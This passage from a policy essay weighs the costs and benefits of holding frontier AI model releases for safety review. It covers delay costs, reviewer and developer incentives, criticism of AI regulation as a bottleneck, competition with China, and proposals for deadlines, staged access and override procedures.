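Nobody can measure *p* precisely, and Ziosi and colleagues note that rapid technological change has left researchers without a stable consensus on frontier AI. But people who disagree about *p* can still agree on whether to hold a release. If one adviser puts *p* at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, both should favour a 45-day hold when $100 billion is at stake and oppose it when only $1 billion is at stake. At $10 billion, the break-even chance is 4.5 percent, which falls between their estimates, so they would have to settle their disagreement about *p* first.

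### What a day of delay costs

Holding a release may cost the largest developers more than $5 million a day. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Older models stay on sale during a hold, but customers move to new ones quickly. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in one recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, holding it back would cost about $18 million a day. A 45-day hold would then break even at a 1.6 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, and even a certain loss of $1 billion would not justify it.

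The revenue a developer loses during a delay is only a rough measure of what society loses. Some customers would buy from a competitor, so the developer's loss is partly another company's gain. But a security team that could have used the new model to repair a flaw may lose far more than the subscription price.

Share prices are also a poor guide to what a developer loses by holding a release. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced its release hold and training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. The same article quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the earlier hold on Mythos.

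### Weak reviews and wrongful refusals

A review that misses hazards still causes the full delay, and even long reviews miss some. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 percent of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, and cites an American figure of 2.9 percent. These percentages do not give *d* directly because they leave out the dangerous drugs that reviewers stopped. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify an AI risk report that a determined developer would find hard to game. If he is right, *d* would be low for AI.

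A review can also refuse a safe model. If it refuses a fraction *f* of safe models, and each refusal causes a loss of *K*, the expected loss from the hold rises by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*. The table shows the lowest *p* at which a hold is worthwhile, changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the first example | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.45% |
| Published weights | 22.5% | 0.225% |
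| Hold of two days instead of 45 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Review catches half of real hazards | 90% | 0.9% |
| Review catches a fifth of real hazards | Never worth it | 2.25% |
| Review refuses one safe model in ten, at $1 billion each | 54% | 0.65% |

In the invented case, the longer test would delay the launch by only two days. After the evaluator's first results, few people would put the chance of a real hazard below 2 percent, so the hold would be worthwhile even if the hazard would cause only a $1 billion loss. A 45-day hold on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

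### Who pays for each mistake

The calculation also shows how far a developer's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose the developer bears the full cost of a delay but expects to pay only a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business. For a $100 billion loss, its break-even chance is 4.5 percent, ten times the figure for society as a whole. If it thinks the chance is 2 percent, it does better by releasing, even though a hold would save society $1 billion on average and cost $225 million.

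Stricter liability would narrow this gap. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety legislation. Zvi agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. A company cannot pay more than it owns. A $100 billion judgment would have taken most of the roughly $132 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and most developers have far less.

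Developers tend not to hold a release long enough, but officials have the opposite incentive. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, but the people who would have benefited from an earlier release may never find out what they missed. A review body therefore tends to hold releases too long.

### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, expects any review body to become a bottleneck. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports his warning that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval." The DMV is the American driver-licensing office, known for long waits. Sacks was attacking a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on FINRA. According to Fortune (2026), the proposed process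 would be voluntary at first, and developers would pay for the tests. In a longer quotation in Freedom Bunker, Sacks called the word "self-regulatory" a fig leaf for a government agency and noted that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products.

The calculation supports him if AI reviews take as long as many EPA reviews do. Holding a release for a year at $5 million a day costs $1.8 billion. The break-even chance of a $100 billion loss then rises to 3.65 percent, and a hold to prevent a $1 billion loss is never worthwhile.

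Drug regulation offers some evidence on the effects of faster reviews. From 1992, American drug companies paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for targets on review times, and the agency used the money to hire staff. The median review time fell from nearly three years in 1993 to 15 months in 2007, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Quantifying High Cost Of Caution May Speed Drug Approval Process*, which argues for faster approvals. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most about 56,000 years of life.

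A single drug could cancel the apparent gain from faster review. The painkiller Vioxx reached the market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 1,300 to more than 60,000. If each death took away 16 years of life, about 19,000 deaths would cancel even the highest estimate of the gain. A slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. Still, a fast system can do well for years and then lose all it gained through one mistake, which is also the main worry about frontier models.

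An AI regulator could avoid a queue quite cheaply because there are so few frontier models to review. If developers submitted 30 models a year and each review took 45 days, about four would be under review at any time. With four review teams, a queue would form whenever several developers finished at once, as they often do. Eight teams would leave room for these busy periods. If each team cost $10 million a year, the four extra teams would cost $40 million a year, as much as delaying one model by eight days.

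### Losing ground to China

Sacks also argues that reviews would handicap American developers because China would not adopt the same constraints. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, he blamed the competition partly on a push for government approval of AI models. But no American law required such approval at the time, and June's two restrictions had each lasted less than three weeks, so they can hardly explain Moonshot's progress.

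His argument about the future is better. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months, and a 45-day hold would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

A developer can continue its research and train its next model while a release is on hold, unless the hold also covers internal work. If every release were held for 45 days, customers would get each model 45 days late, but the delay would not grow from one model to the next. The developer would lose revenue and user feedback, and Chinese competitors would have to wait longer to study the model's answers and train their own models on them.

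The calculation can include the strategic cost. With a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, and the other assumptions unchanged, a 45-day hold is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than about $56 million a day. For the hold not to be worthwhile, the lost lead would have to cost the country about $50 million a day on top of the commercial loss. Someone who believes that a few weeks could decide a military contest might accept a much higher figure, but would then need to explain why the government could not use the model during the hold. Amodei, as Zvi summarizes him, answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

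### Rules that favour the largest companies

Sacks and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, suspect that the largest developers want rules that keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam argues that companies able to afford "armies of lawyers" will write the rules and shut out competitors. Kahn accepts that big companies usually comply with regulation more easily, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

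A size threshold answers part of the objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, so most start-ups would never face review. The danger is to companies crossing the threshold for the first time. An established developer can sell its older models during a hold, but a company awaiting approval for its first frontier model may have little else to sell and could run out of money.

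Incumbents could also influence what the tests measure. A standard built around one company's safeguards would cost its competitors more to meet. The reviewing body could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, rotating the experts who write them and giving priority to a newcomer's first model. It could do all of this and still hold the model's release while a serious concern is unresolved.

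### Officials who misuse the power

Le Pogam's other objection is that the regulator becomes a single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously, since its prospectus lists three clashes with the US government in 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June, and the company warned investors that something similar could happen again.

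A fail-closed rule makes it easier for an official to hurt a company deliberately. Under an emergency-order system, the official has to sign an order and state a ground for it, which a court can examine. Under a fail-closed rule, the official can block a release by not acting on the company's file. The company would then have to show a judge that the delay was deliberate and not just the result of a staff shortage.

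But companies would still face political pressure if the government had no power to block releases, as the June export controls showed. Anthropic now asks for a specific power with safeguards against misuse, so Le Pogam's criticism fits Amodei's essay better than the company's full proposal. A good safeguard would be to divide the work. Independent evaluators would judge the evidence, an official would decide within a fixed time, and a court could take over the decision if the official missed the deadline. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need the evaluators' help or would have to contradict them in writing.

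### Will people still raise concerns?

A rule that lets one doubt stop a launch may discourage people from expressing doubts. In the invented case, a two-day delay caused by the evaluator's report would cost the company at least $10 million. She may want another contract next year, and an employee in her place would have to face colleagues who had worked towards the launch date for months. If the longer test finds nothing, either may hesitate to report the next concern. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

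Managers may also try to keep doubts out of the record. They could ask an evaluator to replace "I cannot rule it out" with "we found no conclusive evidence," or they could commission fewer tests. A concern can then disappear from the record before anyone solves it, as the O-ring problem did in NASA's tracking system.

Report-based escalation makes it easier to raise a concern because a report does not delay the launch. Staff may therefore report more, including doubts they would not stop a release for and might keep to themselves under a fail-closed rule for fear of the consequences. But if an evaluator reports a concern and the model still goes on sale as planned, she may decide the report was a waste of time and not file another. Staff may also file reports mainly to protect themselves, until an official receives hundreds and cannot tell which ones matter.

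A company can reduce both problems by making different people responsible for raising a concern and prolonging the hold. Any written concern about a severe risk could stop the release for 24 hours. A safety officer would then have to extend or end the hold and give reasons. The evaluator who raised the concern would be responsible for at most one day's delay, and she would know that someone had to answer her. The company could also promise to pay her in full whatever she finds, and judge employees on whether a concern was reasonable when they raised it.

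The cost of holding a release also depends on whether the company reviews concerns one at a time or all at once. Suppose staff raise 20 concerns, each takes two days to review, and each day of delay costs $5 million. Reviewing them in turn delays the launch by 40 days and costs $200 million, while having separate teams review them at the same time delays it by two days and costs $10 million. The shorter delay also gives staff much less reason to keep quiet about further concerns.

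### Making a hold shorter and cheaper

The least disruptive hold is one that ends before the planned release date. If the evaluator had received the model a week earlier, she could have run the five-day test without delaying the launch. A company can require outside tests to begin at least 30 days before release and decide beforehand which results would lead to a hold. Mengesha proposes that developers file such "if-then" plans with a public authority, and possibly put up a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own conditions are met.

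If a deadline passes without a decision, the release should stay on hold and the decision should move to someone else. Inside a company, a case the safety officer has not settled in five days could go to the board's safety committee. In government, it could go from the agency to a court. This prevents one person from blocking a release by staying silent.

Too short a deadline makes the review worse. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes more often require safety measures later, although these drugs also tend to have less evidence behind them. Suppose a 45-day review of a model catches 90 percent of real hazards, a 15-day review catches 60 percent, and the longer review costs $150 million more. If a hazard could cause a $100 billion loss, half of it avertable after release, the longer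 review is the better choice when the chance of a real hazard is above 1 percent.

A delay costs less with **staged access**, in which vetted customers can use a hosted model during the hold. Suppose these customers provide 40 percent of the model's daily value and carry 5 percent of the risk. A 45-day hold on everyone else then costs $135 million instead of $225 million, and the chance of a $100 billion loss at which the hold breaks even falls from 0.45 percent to about 0.28 percent. A developer that plans to publish weights can do the same by hosting the model itself first and publishing the weights only after the review.

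The length of a hold could depend on the severity of the concern. A possible $1 billion loss might justify a hold of a few days, and a possible $100 billion loss a hold of several weeks. The rule has to define these tiers in advance, since a launch team will want every concern in the lowest one. Drug regulation shows how common exceptions can become. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that over half of the products approved since 1980 had used at least one special designation or faster route.

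In the invented case, the hold could continue only because the safety officer was ill. A deputy from outside the launch team, with full power to decide, would prevent this. The company should name both people before the tests begin, so that nobody can choose a more agreeable decision-maker after seeing the results.

A release may sometimes be justified while the concern is still open, for instance when defenders urgently need the model to repair a flaw that attackers are already using. The chief executive could then override the hold by signing a short statement that gives estimates of *p*, *L* and *s*, the evidence for them and the safeguards relied on. The evaluator and the board would receive the statement before the launch and could add their objections. Each override should cover only one release, and a second one for the same concern should need the board's approval. Otherwise overrides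 could become routine, as Mulloy's waivers did at NASA.
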